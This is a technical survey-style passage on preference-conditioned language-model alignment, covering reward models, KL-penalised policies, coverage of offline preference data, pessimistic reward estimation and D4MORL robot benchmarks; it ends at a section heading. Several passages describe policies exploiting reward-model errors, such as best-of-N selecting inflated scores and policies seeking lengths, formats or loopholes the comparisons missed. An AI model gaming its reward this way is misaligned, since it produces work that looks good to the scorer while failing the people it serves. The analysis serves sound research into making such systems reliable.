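# Estimating when a requested trade-off lies outside what offline preference data can support

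## What a requested trade-off is, and three ways it can fall outside the data

A requested trade-off is an instruction to a language model about how to balance conflicting qualities. The usual example is an assistant scored on helpfulness and harmlessness. Someone running a homework service for children wants a more cautious assistant than a toxicologist does, and can express that preference in numbers. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) put those numbers at the start of the prompt, so the model receives "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" followed by the user's question.

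The model learns what the numbers mean from human judgements of earlier responses. Often these judgements are offline preference data, a fixed set of annotated responses or comparisons that does not grow during training. The dataset has plenty of evidence about some balances and little or none about others, but the model accepts a request for any of them. If a user asks for 99% harmlessness, the model returns a fluent answer whether or not the dataset contains anything relevant to that request.

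### From comparisons to scores

Annotators usually see a prompt and two responses and pick the better one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, train on part of BeaverTails, a safety dataset with separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness for each pair, so the response judged more helpful can also be judged more harmful.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such picks into scores. It supposes that each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r(x, y)*, and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

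$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so the scores have no natural zero, and adding ten to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that the formula also rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A).

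A reward model is a network trained to compute *r*. Training minimises the average of −log σ(*r(x, y_w)* − *r(x, y_l)*), where *y_w* is the response the annotator chose and *y_l* is the one they rejected, so the penalty is larger when the rejected response scores higher. Once trained, the network returns a score for any text, including text unlike anything the annotators compared.

When each objective has its own reward model, every response gets a list of scores, called its reward vector. The table shows four possible responses to "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?", with invented scores between 0 and 1. The last three columns give each response's weighted total under three requested trade-offs.

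| Response | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 80% harmless, 20% helpful | 50% each | 20% harmless, 80% helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Refusal plus one general warning | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Short guarded answer | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Full chemical detail | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Each total is *w·r*, the sum of each score times its weight, where the weights *w* are non-negative and sum to one. Asking for "80% harmless" therefore makes one point of harmlessness worth four points of helpfulness, rather than describing the answer itself. This ratio means little unless the scores share a scale, and reward models have different ranges. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) rescales each objective to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one to address this.

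All four responses lie on the Pareto front of this set: moving from any one to another gains on one objective and loses on the other. If every weight is positive, the winner always lies on the front. But a response on the front may not win under any weights, and the refusal with a warning never does. The point halfway between the plain refusal and the short answer has the same helpfulness (0.35) and more harmlessness (0.875), so one of those two responses always outscores it. A user who wants the refusal with a warning therefore cannot ask for it with weights. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, cite this limit of linear weighting as a reason to look beyond it. They trained agents on nine weightings in a toy game where a fisherman can catch fish or gather wood, and one of the two goods often crowded out the other.

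### From scores to a model that takes requests

A policy is a language model treated as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. A preference-conditioned policy, π(*y* | *x, w*), is a single model that takes the weights as an input. It can serve many trade-offs without training a separate policy for each weight vector, which would quickly require a lot of compute. During training, the software draws a weight vector, writes it into the prompt, samples a response and gives it the reward *w·r*.

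Reward alone is a poor guide, because the reward model is only an approximation fitted to limited data. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy, the model as it stood before preference optimisation:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, w\cdot r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, and β sets its price. The problem has an exact solution, on which Zhou and colleagues build their method:

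$$\pi^*(y \mid x, w) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(w\cdot r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x,w)}$$

*Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. In the table, at 80% harmless, the refusal scores 0.36 higher than the full chemical detail. That difference multiplies the refusal's odds relative to the detailed answer by about 1.4 when β is 1, and by about 37 when β is 0.1. A response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, however high its score.

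Best-of-N sampling gets a similar effect without training the policy. As Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, the method draws *N* responses from the base model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the top scorer. For a requested trade-off, the score is the weighted sum *w·r*, so changing the weights only requires recomputing the sum. However, among many candidates, a few have badly inflated scores, and choosing the top scorer tends to select them. In one of their tests on grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with *N* at first and then fell, while the reward model's scores stayed high.

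### Three meanings of "outside"

A requested trade-off can be "outside the data" in at least three ways, and a check for one can miss the others.

The model may not have been trained on the requested weights. If training drew harmlessness weights only between 30% and 70%, and a user writes "Be 95% harmless, 5% helpful," the model may continue the trend, behave as it does at 70%, or do something odd. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls the requests far from every trained one the preference coverage gap. Best-of-N with an ordinary base model cannot fail this way, because the model that writes the text never receives the weights.

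A request may call for a combination of scores that no response in the data reaches. Some systems take target scores instead of weights, such as "harmlessness 0.95, helpfulness 0.90." In the table, the refusal achieves the first score and the full detail achieves the second, but nothing achieves both. Yang and colleagues, whose system takes targets of this kind, plotted the scores in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an assistant, and found them bunched in the middle with few near the front. A region may be empty because no such response exists, or because a good enough writer could produce one but nobody did, and the dataset alone cannot settle which.

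Ordinary weights can produce a combination of target scores that no training example reaches. Yang and colleagues convert users' weights into target scores. If an objective has at least an equal share of the weight, their preferred rule sets its target to the highest score for that objective in the training data. A request for 50% harmlessness and 50% helpfulness therefore asks for the highest scores in the data on both objectives at once.

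A request can also fall outside the data because annotators never judged the kind of response it calls for. Suppose a user writes "Be 50% harmless, 50% helpful. Write a complete safety manual for a school chemistry laboratory." The weights are in the middle of the range, and the prompt sets no target score. But if annotators only compared answers of two or three paragraphs, they never judged anything as long as a complete manual. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a reward model may learn that length predicts preference, and how the policy then finds lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the comparisons. The book uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training responses and how well it does on those of the optimised policy.

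The reason, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is that even perfect comparison data determine only the relative probabilities of the responses they contain. If the best policy would use a response that is missing from the data, the data don't determine that response's probability, so policies that differ greatly in how often they produce it fit the comparisons equally well.

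The training method affects a policy's risk of producing responses outside the data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Song and colleagues show that a DPO policy can produce responses from outside the data, whereas training that samples from the current policy and penalises KL divergence keeps it to responses the reference policy could have generated. This helps, but those responses need not match what annotators saw.

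### Gaps, edges and thin evidence

Interpolation fills a gap inside the range the data span, while extrapolation goes beyond that range. With two objectives, the weights reduce to one number, so the two are easy to tell apart. He and colleagues trained on eleven weight vectors, from all weight on one objective to all weight on the other in steps of 0.1. A request for 37% is new to their model but falls between the trained weights of 30% and 40%. They tested four random sets of unseen weights and reported no obvious loss of performance. They said this measures interpolation because training had included both end points, which left no possible request outside the range. Reward models scored the responses, so the test provides evidence about untrained weights but very little about unjudged responses.

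Target scores are harder to check. The request for 0.95 and 0.90 lies within the recorded range of each score, so a check of one objective at a time will pass it. The gap is visible only in the joint distribution. Responses have no obvious axis, so whether a 3,000-word manual lies "between" known examples depends on how one measures similarity between texts.

A second distinction concerns how much evidence there is. Support is a yes-or-no matter. In the version that Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give for decisions in general, the data must have non-zero probability wherever the policy does. Coverage is a matter of degree, and a common measure is the largest ratio between the two:

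$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C$$

Here μ is the distribution that produced the dataset, and a smaller *C* means better coverage. If a policy writes in a certain style half the time, and that style makes up one in a thousand of the annotated responses, support holds but the ratio is 500. In a dataset of 10,000 responses, only about ten examples would cover half of what the policy writes.

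Weights can have the same problem. Lee and colleagues drew training weights from several distributions, each of which could in principle produce any balance. The distribution that favours the centre puts more than 90% of the weight on the first objective in fewer than one draw in a thousand, compared with about one in five for the distribution that favours the edges. Sampling from the centre worked well enough for harmlessness against helpfulness, but it collapsed the front for humour against helpfulness, and sampling from the edges restored the front. Thin coverage is therefore only a warning, because how much harm it does depends on the objectives, and nobody knew in advance which pair would suffer.

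Song and colleagues distinguish global coverage, where one bound must hold for every conceivable policy, from local coverage, where it must hold only for policies within a set KL divergence of the reference. They prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee reaching the best policy, while local coverage can be enough for methods that sample from the current policy. The reason, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), is that good responses missing from a fixed dataset supply no gradient, so training does not push the policy towards them.

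Even the local condition is stricter than it seems, because KL divergence is an average and can stay small when a policy departs sharply from the reference policy on a single response. By a bound in Song and colleagues' paper, a policy with a divergence of just 1 can give 10% probability to a response that the reference policy produces about five times in a million.

Huang and colleagues analyze how poor coverage limits quality when a system selects among sampled responses. Their *C* is an average of the ratio instead of its maximum, with the base model in place of μ. They show that for any selection method there are cases where the shortfall in true quality is at least a quarter of √(*C*·ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's responses. Quadrupling *C* doubles this lower bound, and more computation does not reduce it.

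### Errors that no new label corrects

These problems would matter less if the dataset could grow. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives long manuals a high score, so the policy writes more of them. If annotators keep judging the policy's output, they mark the manuals down and the score drops. With a fixed dataset, no new judgements correct the score, and the policy keeps writing long manuals.

Offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from records alone, faces the same difficulty. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the task as answering "what if" questions about what would have happened had the system acted differently from the record. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that training updates value estimates only at the recorded actions, so the mismatch between policy and data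 can grow without limit. Maximisation also favours overestimates, because the program repeatedly picks options whose scores are too high and passes over those whose scores are too low. *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (2021) calls the resulting error "non-rectifiable" during training.

The word "online" is confusing here because Song and colleagues use it for training that samples fresh responses from the policy but scores them with a reward model fitted to the old comparisons. This adds no new human evidence. Collecting more comparisons in advance would probably not help much either, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* expresses doubt that any dataset fixed beforehand will cover enough for the strongest models.

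There are two questions to ask of any system that accepts requested trade-offs. How does it detect a request that the data do not support? When it detects one, does it stay close to familiar responses, substitute a nearby request, or refuse? Some methods address only the second question. For example, a KL penalty keeps every response near the reference policy, whether or not the data support the request.

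## Computing the uncertainty of a request in a linear reward model

We can calculate whether offline preference data support a request when the reward is a weighted sum of features known in advance and the data are comparisons between pairs of responses. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) derives how precisely such data determine the reward, and how a cautious system should choose where the reward remains uncertain. Language models violate several of the assumptions behind this calculation, but the linear case still shows what makes a request unreliable, and that extreme weights are not in themselves the cause.

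### What a comparison measures

A feature is a number that describes a response, and φ(*x, y*) is the list of features for response *y* to prompt *x*. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a parameter and adds up the results, so *r(x, y)* = θ·φ(*x, y*), where θ is the list of parameters. In a language model, φ is usually the output of the network with its last layer removed, which is a long list of numbers with no plain meaning. A simpler example has two readable features, the number of specific instructions in an answer about household chemicals and the number of safety warnings. If θ = (0.3, 0), each instruction adds 0.3 points to the reward and warnings add nothing.

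The score gap in the Bradley-Terry model is now θ·*z*, where *z* is the difference between the two responses' features. Each comparison therefore gives evidence about θ only in the direction of *z*. If both responses in every pair contain the same number of warnings, we cannot estimate the reward weight on warnings, however many comparisons we collect.

Suppose the dataset holds 100 comparisons. In ninety of them, one response has one more instruction and one fewer warning than the other, so *z* = (1, −1). In the other ten, one response has one more of each, so *z* = (1, 1). The matrix Σ adds up the products of these differences:

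$$\Sigma = \sum_i z_i z_i^{\top} = 90\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} + 10\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}100&-80\\-80&100\end{pmatrix}$$

The entries of 100 mean that the number of instructions differed in every pair, and so did the number of warnings. The −80 means that the answer with more instructions usually had fewer warnings, so the dataset has little evidence about answers with more of both. Checking one feature at a time would miss this gap, because the data appear to cover each feature thoroughly.

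### The uncertainty of a shift

A request changes what the policy writes. Let *v* be the change in the policy's average features, measured from the reference policy. If θ̂ is the fitted parameter vector, the estimated gain from the change is *v*·θ̂, and the uncertainty of that gain is

$$u(v) = c\,\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

where *c* is a constant that depends on the confidence level. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* gives the reasoning. Take two parameter vectors, θ₁ and θ₂, that fit the comparisons about equally well. Their squared disagreement, summed over the recorded pairs, is (θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀΣ(θ₁ − θ₂), and it must be small. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, their disagreement about the new shift is at most √(*v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*) times the square root of that sum. The formula therefore measures how much a small error on judged pairs can grow when the policy does something new.

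Call (1, −1) the swap, because it trades a warning for an instruction, and (1, 1) the addition. The inverse matrix is

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{3600}\begin{pmatrix}100&80\\80&100\end{pmatrix}$$

With *c* = 1, the uncertainty of the swap is √(40/3600) = 0.105, and that of the addition is √(360/3600) = 0.316. The swap is supported by nine times as many comparisons as the addition and has a third of the uncertainty.

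The change (1, 0), which adds one instruction and leaves the warnings alone, has an uncertainty of 0.167, even though no pair in the dataset isolates it. It lies halfway between the swap and the addition, so in a linear model its value is the average of theirs. If the linear assumption is true, there can be decent evidence about a response even when it is new.

If all 100 pairs had been swaps, Σ would have no inverse and the uncertainty of the addition would be infinite. This is the linear version of missing support, whereas with ten additions the data has support but thin coverage. Both papers allow a small number λ to be added to the diagonal of Σ, which makes the uncertainty finite. With 100 swaps and λ = 1, the uncertainty of the addition is 1.41. This figure comes from a prior limit on the size of θ, not from any annotator's judgement.

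### Choosing by the lower bound

Zhu and colleagues turn the uncertainty into a decision rule called pessimistic maximum likelihood. It has four steps:

1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood, which is the statistical name for ordinary reward-model training.
2. Keep every θ that the comparisons cannot rule out, meaning every θ with (θ − θ̂)ᵀΣ(θ − θ̂) ≤ *c*². With two features, these form an ellipse around θ̂. In the example it is three times as long in the direction of the addition as in the direction of the swap.
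3. For each candidate policy, find the θ in the ellipse that makes its shift look worst. This needs no search, because the worst value is always *v*·θ̂ − *u(v)*.
4. Choose the policy with the highest worst value.

If θ̂ = (0.3, 0), the swap and the addition both have an estimated gain of 0.30, so ordinary maximum likelihood ranks them equally. The lower bound on the gain is 0.195 for the swap and −0.016 for the addition. Staying with the reference policy has a guaranteed gain of zero, so a pessimistic rule accepts the swap and rejects the addition.

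The addition fails only narrowly. Its uncertainty is 1/√*m* when *m* pairs differ by (1, 1), so it would have passed with twelve such pairs instead of ten, if the estimate had stayed at 0.30. The same calculation can be used to choose which labels to collect next. An eleventh addition pair would lower the addition's uncertainty from 0.316 to 0.302, while a ninety-first swap pair would change the swap's uncertainty only in the third decimal place. Zhu and colleagues suggest collecting the comparisons whose feature difference has the highest uncertainty.

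A constant of 1 flatters the data. For the summed Σ used here, the theory gives

$$c = C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2} + \lambda B^2}$$

where *d* is the number of features, δ the accepted chance that the bound fails, *B* a limit on the length of θ, and *C* a universal constant to which the theorem attaches no value. The remaining term, γ, is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible score gaps. It matters because annotators nearly always agree when one response is far better, so their choices say little about how much better it is. With two features, δ = 5%, λ = 0, a largest gap of one point and *C* taken as 1, *c* comes to about 11.4. Pessimism then declines the swap as well as the addition, and would need roughly 1,440 comparisons of either kind to accept a gain of 0.30.

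So the formula is more reliable for ranking requests by uncertainty than for setting a threshold for refusal. The addition is three times as uncertain as the swap whatever *c* is, but the threshold depends on *c*, which is only loosely specified by the theory.

The choice of baseline also matters. Scores have no natural zero, so measuring uncertainty from zero can make a response look uncertain even when the data cover it well. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the value of the feature they share, so the uncertainty of either response's absolute score grows without limit as λ shrinks. The uncertainty of the difference between their scores never exceeds 1. Zhu and colleagues recommend the most common feature vector in the data as a baseline. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* typically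 uses the reference policy's average feature vector. With that baseline, the chosen policy is, with high probability, at least as good as the reference policy, however poor the coverage.

That guarantee holds when the penalty applies to the policy's average shift. The paper also offers a version that subtracts each response's uncertainty from its score. If a policy makes the addition half the time and its reverse, (−1, −1), the other half, its average shift is zero. The policy-level penalty is then also zero, but the response-level version subtracts 0.316 from every response's score. This version is more cautious than it needs to be, but it changes only the score, so it works with standard reinforcement learning software.

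### Covering one policy or all of them

Pessimism reduces how much the dataset must cover. The chosen policy can fall short of a better one because the procedure underestimated the better policy, overestimated the chosen one, or both. A valid lower bound never overestimates a policy, so the shortfall comes only from underestimating the better policy and is at most twice that policy's uncertainty. The data therefore need to cover the better policy but can be sparse elsewhere, a condition Jiang and Xie call single-policy coverage. Ordinary maximum likelihood may choose any policy whose estimated score happens to be too high, so it needs all-policy coverage, which means data good enough to identify every bad policy.

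Suppose the addition is worth nothing and the swap is worth 0.30. With only ten comparisons, the estimate for the addition could easily be 0.35, and maximum likelihood would choose it. The lower bounds are 0.034 for the addition and 0.195 for the swap, so pessimism still chooses the swap. Zhu and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist however many comparisons the dataset holds. In a problem they construct with four possible responses, maximum likelihood always loses at least 0.1 points on average, while pessimism's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. They also show that when the best policy is well covered, no method can improve on pessimism's worst-case rate by more than a constant factor.

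The term "single-policy" is a little misleading for a system that accepts requested trade-offs, because each weight vector has its own best policy. To honour every request, the system needs data that cover all of these best policies. This is less demanding than covering every conceivable policy, but a dataset may still cover the best policy for some weights and not for others.

### Why extreme weights are not unreliable in themselves

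It is tempting to suppose that a request for 95% harmlessness is riskier than a request for 50%, because it is further from the middle. For a fixed response, this is wrong. Let *e_k* be the error in the estimated score for objective *k*. Since the weights are non-negative and sum to one,

$$\left|w\cdot \hat r - w\cdot r^*\right| = \Big|\sum_k w_k e_k\Big| \le \sum_k w_k |e_k| \le \max_k |e_k|$$

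where *r̂* is the estimated reward vector and *r** the true one. The error of the weighted score never exceeds the largest error on a single objective. If the harmlessness score is off by 0.05 and the helpfulness score by 0.20, the weighted score is off by at most 0.125 at equal weights, and by at most 0.06 at 95% harmlessness. Here the extreme request is the more reliable one.

The same holds for a shift in behaviour. If annotators judged the same pairs on both objectives, both objectives have the same Σ, and the formula gives the same *u(v)* for a weighted reward as for either objective alone, whatever the weights. If annotators judged different pairs for each objective, an extreme weight makes the request depend almost entirely on one objective's data, which is a problem only if those data are the poorer ones.

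The weights determine how the policy shifts. Suppose the fitted parameters are (−0.3, 0.6) for harmlessness and (0.6, −0.3) for helpfulness, so each objective rewards one feature and penalises the other. Suppose also that the features of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with a variance of one in every direction. Counts of warnings can't follow this distribution exactly, but assuming it keeps the arithmetic short. Under these assumptions, the KL-penalised policy from the previous section shifts its average features by exactly the weighted sum of the parameters divided by β. The table uses β = 0.15 and *c* = 1.

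| Request | Weighted parameters | Shift (instructions, warnings) | Estimated gain | Uncertainty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% harmless | (−0.30, 0.60) | (−2, 4) | 3.00 | 0.447 | 2.553 |
| 50% each | (0.15, 0.15) | (1, 1) | 0.30 | 0.316 | −0.016 |
| One third harmless, two thirds helpful | (0.30, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.60 | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| 100% helpful | (0.60, −0.30) | (4, −2) | 3.00 | 0.447 | 2.553 |

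The balanced request is the only one that fails. Swapping warnings for instructions has opposite effects on harmlessness and helpfulness, and at equal weights these effects cancel out. This leaves only the addition, for which the dataset has ten comparisons. A detector that flagged requests by their distance from 50% would flag the other requests and miss this one.

The two extreme requests pass by a wide margin, but that margin may be unreliable. A shift of (−2, 4) means two fewer instructions and four more warnings, and no pair in the dataset differed by more than one of either. The linear model assigns the same value to the fourth extra warning as to the first. If annotators stop valuing extra warnings after the second, the estimated gain of 3.00 is far too high, and the formula won't reveal the error. Gain and uncertainty grow in the same proportion along any one direction, so whether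 a request passes the pessimistic test depends only on its direction, however large the shift.

Extreme weights become unreliable because one objective, with nothing to offset it, can push the policy far towards responses that nobody judged. The weighted score was accurate for the responses in the dataset, but the policy no longer writes them. Something similar happens in real training without any extreme request. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a trained policy whose harmlessness scores lay in the upper tail of those in the harmlessness comparisons, and calls them nearly out of distribution.

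### A required minimum instead of weights

Some requests set a minimum for one goal, as in "be as safe as possible, but at least this helpful." *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) extends the linear theory to this case. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Two oracles, or sources of preference judgements, judge the same pairs of responses. The system maximises the average score from one oracle, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the average score from the other above a minimum.

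Their algorithm turns the floor into a weight. It maximises *r₁* + λ*r₂*, where *r₂* is the score with the floor and λ is now a multiplier that the algorithm adjusts until the policy meets the floor. If the two scores have errors of at most ε₁ and ε₂, the combined score has an error of at most ε₁ + λε₂. Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights sum to one and keeps the error no larger than the larger of ε₁ and ε₂, which is consistent with the bound for weights. But on the original scale, a demanding floor requires a large λ, so any error in *r₂* adds more to the combined error.

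The theory also shows that errors of the same size in the two scores can cause different losses. An error of ε₁ in the score being maximised causes a loss of at most ε₁²/2 when the KL coefficient is 1, or 0.005 points for an error of 0.1. In the cautious version of the algorithm, an error of 0.1 in the score with the floor can cause a loss of 0.2 points for every unit of λ. This suggests spending more of a limited annotation budget on the objective with the floor.

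The cautious version can refuse a request. It raises the floor by ε₂ so that a policy that passes on estimated scores will, with high probability, also pass on true ones. If it finds no policy that clears the raised floor, it stops and reports that it has nothing to certify. The request may still be possible, because the data may be too limited to tell. If some policy truly exceeds the original floor by more than 2ε₂, the algorithm will find one to certify.

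A floor on reward needs a zero point, which preference comparisons do not supply. Latham and Moharrami point out that setting the floor relative to the reference policy avoids this problem but changes the request. Their guarantee also holds only on average over prompts, so a policy can meet the floor and still give a useless answer to a particular user's question.

A test of the method used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with about 74,000 training comparisons labelled separately for safety and helpfulness. A frozen text encoder turned each prompt and response into 768 features, and the floor required the policy to gain 70% of the available improvement in estimated helpfulness. The average estimated shortfall fell from 0.239 under the reference policy to 0.0006 on the training data, and to zero on the test data, while the estimated safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. This shows that the optimisation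 works, but it is weak evidence about unsupported requests, because all the scores came from fitted rewards and the policy only chose between the two recorded responses for each prompt, so it could not produce a response that annotators had not seen.

The guarantees are also very loose in practice. The longest parameter vector in the experiment had a length of about 116. Using this length as *B* in the paper's basic formula makes 1/γ larger than 10¹⁰⁰, so the error bound equals its cap of 2*B*, or 232 points. The policy actually improved by about 0.3 points.

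### How much carries over to language models

The linear formula tests whether the data cover a shift in features. Much of the theory of offline learning uses a stricter test, the probability ratio that the previous section used to measure coverage. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) prove a typical guarantee, which bounds the shortfall by a term on the order of *H*²√(*C*/*n*), where *H* is the number of decisions in a sequence, *n* the number of recorded sequences and *C* the largest ratio for the best policy. The same dependence holds, up to constants, when annotators only say which of two sequences they prefer.

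For language models, *C* is enormous. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, report that the average ratio between the trained policy and the initial one exceeds exp(25), or about 72 billion, during RLHF. They cite a figure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which relates reward to the square root of the KL divergence. They probably inferred the ratio from the KL divergence, since a divergence of 25 implies an average ratio of at least exp(25). If we treat a whole response as one decision and ignore constants, Ren and Xie's guarantee would require about seven trillion comparisons to reduce the shortfall to 0.1.

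A small change in behaviour can produce a figure this large because, as Jiang and Xie explain, ratios multiply over a sequence of decisions. If a policy makes each token of its response only 5% more probable than the initial model did, the ratio reaches exp(25) after about 512 tokens. Long responses will therefore produce extremely large ratios even when the text reads much the same.

Other evidence supports this. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two released chat models of different sizes, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it. They conclude that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes" in realistic settings. Newer training methods may move models even further from their starting point. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models on long chains of reasoning, drops the KL penalty because such models move far from their starting point anyway. It is not a direct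 comparison, though, because DAPO uses a rule to check the model's final answers and involves no preference data.

A KL penalty limits the ratio. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, note that if scores run from 0 to *R* and the KL penalty has weight β, the best policy's ratio to the reference policy is at most exp(*R*/β). With *R* = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 22,000, and a ratio of exp(25) requires a β of 0.04 or less. They also prove that a policy covers the best policy better as its value approaches the optimum, but their bound contains a factor of roughly exp(2*R*/β). With *R* = 1 and β = 0.1, the policy's value would have to be within two ten-billionths of a point of the optimum for the bound to guarantee an average ratio below 2.

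A coefficient this large can't distinguish between requests, because nearly all of them would count as unsupported. The feature-based uncertainty avoids this problem. Ren and Xie mention that coverage can be tested against only the reward functions under consideration, which is a weaker requirement than a bounded ratio. The linear formula is an example of such a test. A response that never appears in the data has an infinite ratio, but its features may lie in a direction that the comparisons cover well, as they did for the extra instruction with no change in warnings.

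The reliability of this calculation depends on the features. One way they can fail is by leaving out something annotators care about. If φ counts warnings but ignores whether they are correct, a response with four false warnings has the same features as one with four true ones. The calculation then assigns zero uncertainty to moving from one to the other, because it can't detect the difference.

The features may also change. Zhu and colleagues assume that training changes only the last layer and leaves φ fixed, but they acknowledge that InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, could keep training φ along with the reward. If φ changes, a matrix Σ computed from the old features describes a space that the new reward model no longer uses. Latham and Moharrami warn that their confidence bound does not automatically apply to neural reward models trained end to end, and that if the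 true reward is not linear in the features, the resulting error need not vanish with more data.

A developer could freeze the features, fit a linear reward on top and compute *u(v)* for each request. This would rank requests sensibly by how well the comparisons cover them, within the limits of what the frozen features can represent. For a full neural reward model, Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly implementable and point to approximations from offline reinforcement learning and to the penalty for leaving the original policy. Two other substitutes for the missing Σ are disagreement within an ensemble of reward models and a chi-squared penalty, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily than KL divergence does.

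## Simulated robots asked for preferences deleted from their training data

Nobody can say exactly which trade-offs a real set of annotations fails to support. Researchers who train simulated robots avoid this problem by deleting some trade-offs from the data, training on the rest, and then requesting the deleted ones. The simulator measures the outcome directly, so errors in a reward model can't distort the result.

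### The D4MORL benchmark

Most of these experiments use D4MORL, a collection of 1.8 million recorded runs. Zhu, Dang and Grover built it from six tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator for *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (2023). In HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d, the robot has to balance speed against saving energy. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to balance running against jumping, and a harder version adds saving energy as a third objective. In Ant, the robot has to balance movement along two axes.

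Each run, or trajectory, records the robot's states, actions and rewards over at most 500 steps, along with a weight vector. A run's return is its total reward on each objective. An earlier algorithm trained the policies that produced these runs, about 70 policies for Ant and 2,445 for the three-objective Hopper. For each sampled weight vector, the software chose the best-matching policy and recorded its run. The expert data follow that policy exactly. In most of the amateur data, the software multiplied 65% of the actions by a random factor between 0.35 and 1.65.

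The benchmark samples weights from three distributions, which differ in breadth. The broadest is uniform over all feasible weight vectors, and the other two concentrate on the middle. With two objectives, the narrowest keeps each weight between about one third and two thirds.

To find the "best-matching" policy, the software compares the requested weights with each policy's returns, so a request for 60% speed gets a policy that earns about 60% of its total return from speed. The weights therefore describe the behaviour, whereas in the earlier example about cleaning products they set an exchange rate between objectives. This is why Zhu, Dang and Grover exclude some requests as physically impossible. A hopper can't run without leaving the floor, so it can't earn running rewards without also earning some for jumping. If the weights were an exchange rate, "100% running, 0% jumping" would be a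 sensible request to run as fast as possible and ignore the jumping score.

The exclusions leave a narrow range of preference weights. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the running weight in the full Hopper data ranges only from 0.32 to 0.56. In Walker2d, the speed weight ranges from 0.17 to 0.74.

Zhu, Dang and Grover also trained a family of models called Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents (PEDA), which learn to imitate the recorded actions. The strongest, MORvS(P), is a plain feed-forward network that predicts an action from the robot's state, the requested weights and a target return. Behaviour cloning, a simpler baseline, leaves out the target return.

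### Cutting holes in the data

In *MODULI*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) made two versions of each dataset by sorting its runs by their first weight and deleting 30% of them. To test interpolation, they made a Shattered dataset by deleting the runs around three evenly spaced points, a tenth of all the runs at each point. To test extrapolation, they made a Narrow dataset by deleting 15% of the runs from each end.

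The gaps are smaller than you might expect from the 30% figure. If the weights are spread evenly over their range, each gap in the Shattered Walker2d data is about six percentage points wide, so every missing request is within about three points of a covered one. In the Narrow data, the missing ends extend about nine points beyond the covered range in Walker2d and less than four in Hopper. None of these tests includes a request as far outside the data as 99% harmlessness would be when the data stop at 70%.

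Deleting a run from the training data removes both its preference weights and its behaviour. When a robot is asked for a missing preference, its training data therefore lacks that preference and contains few examples of the behaviour it calls for, although runs with neighbouring preferences may show similar behaviour.

### Measuring whether the robot did what was asked

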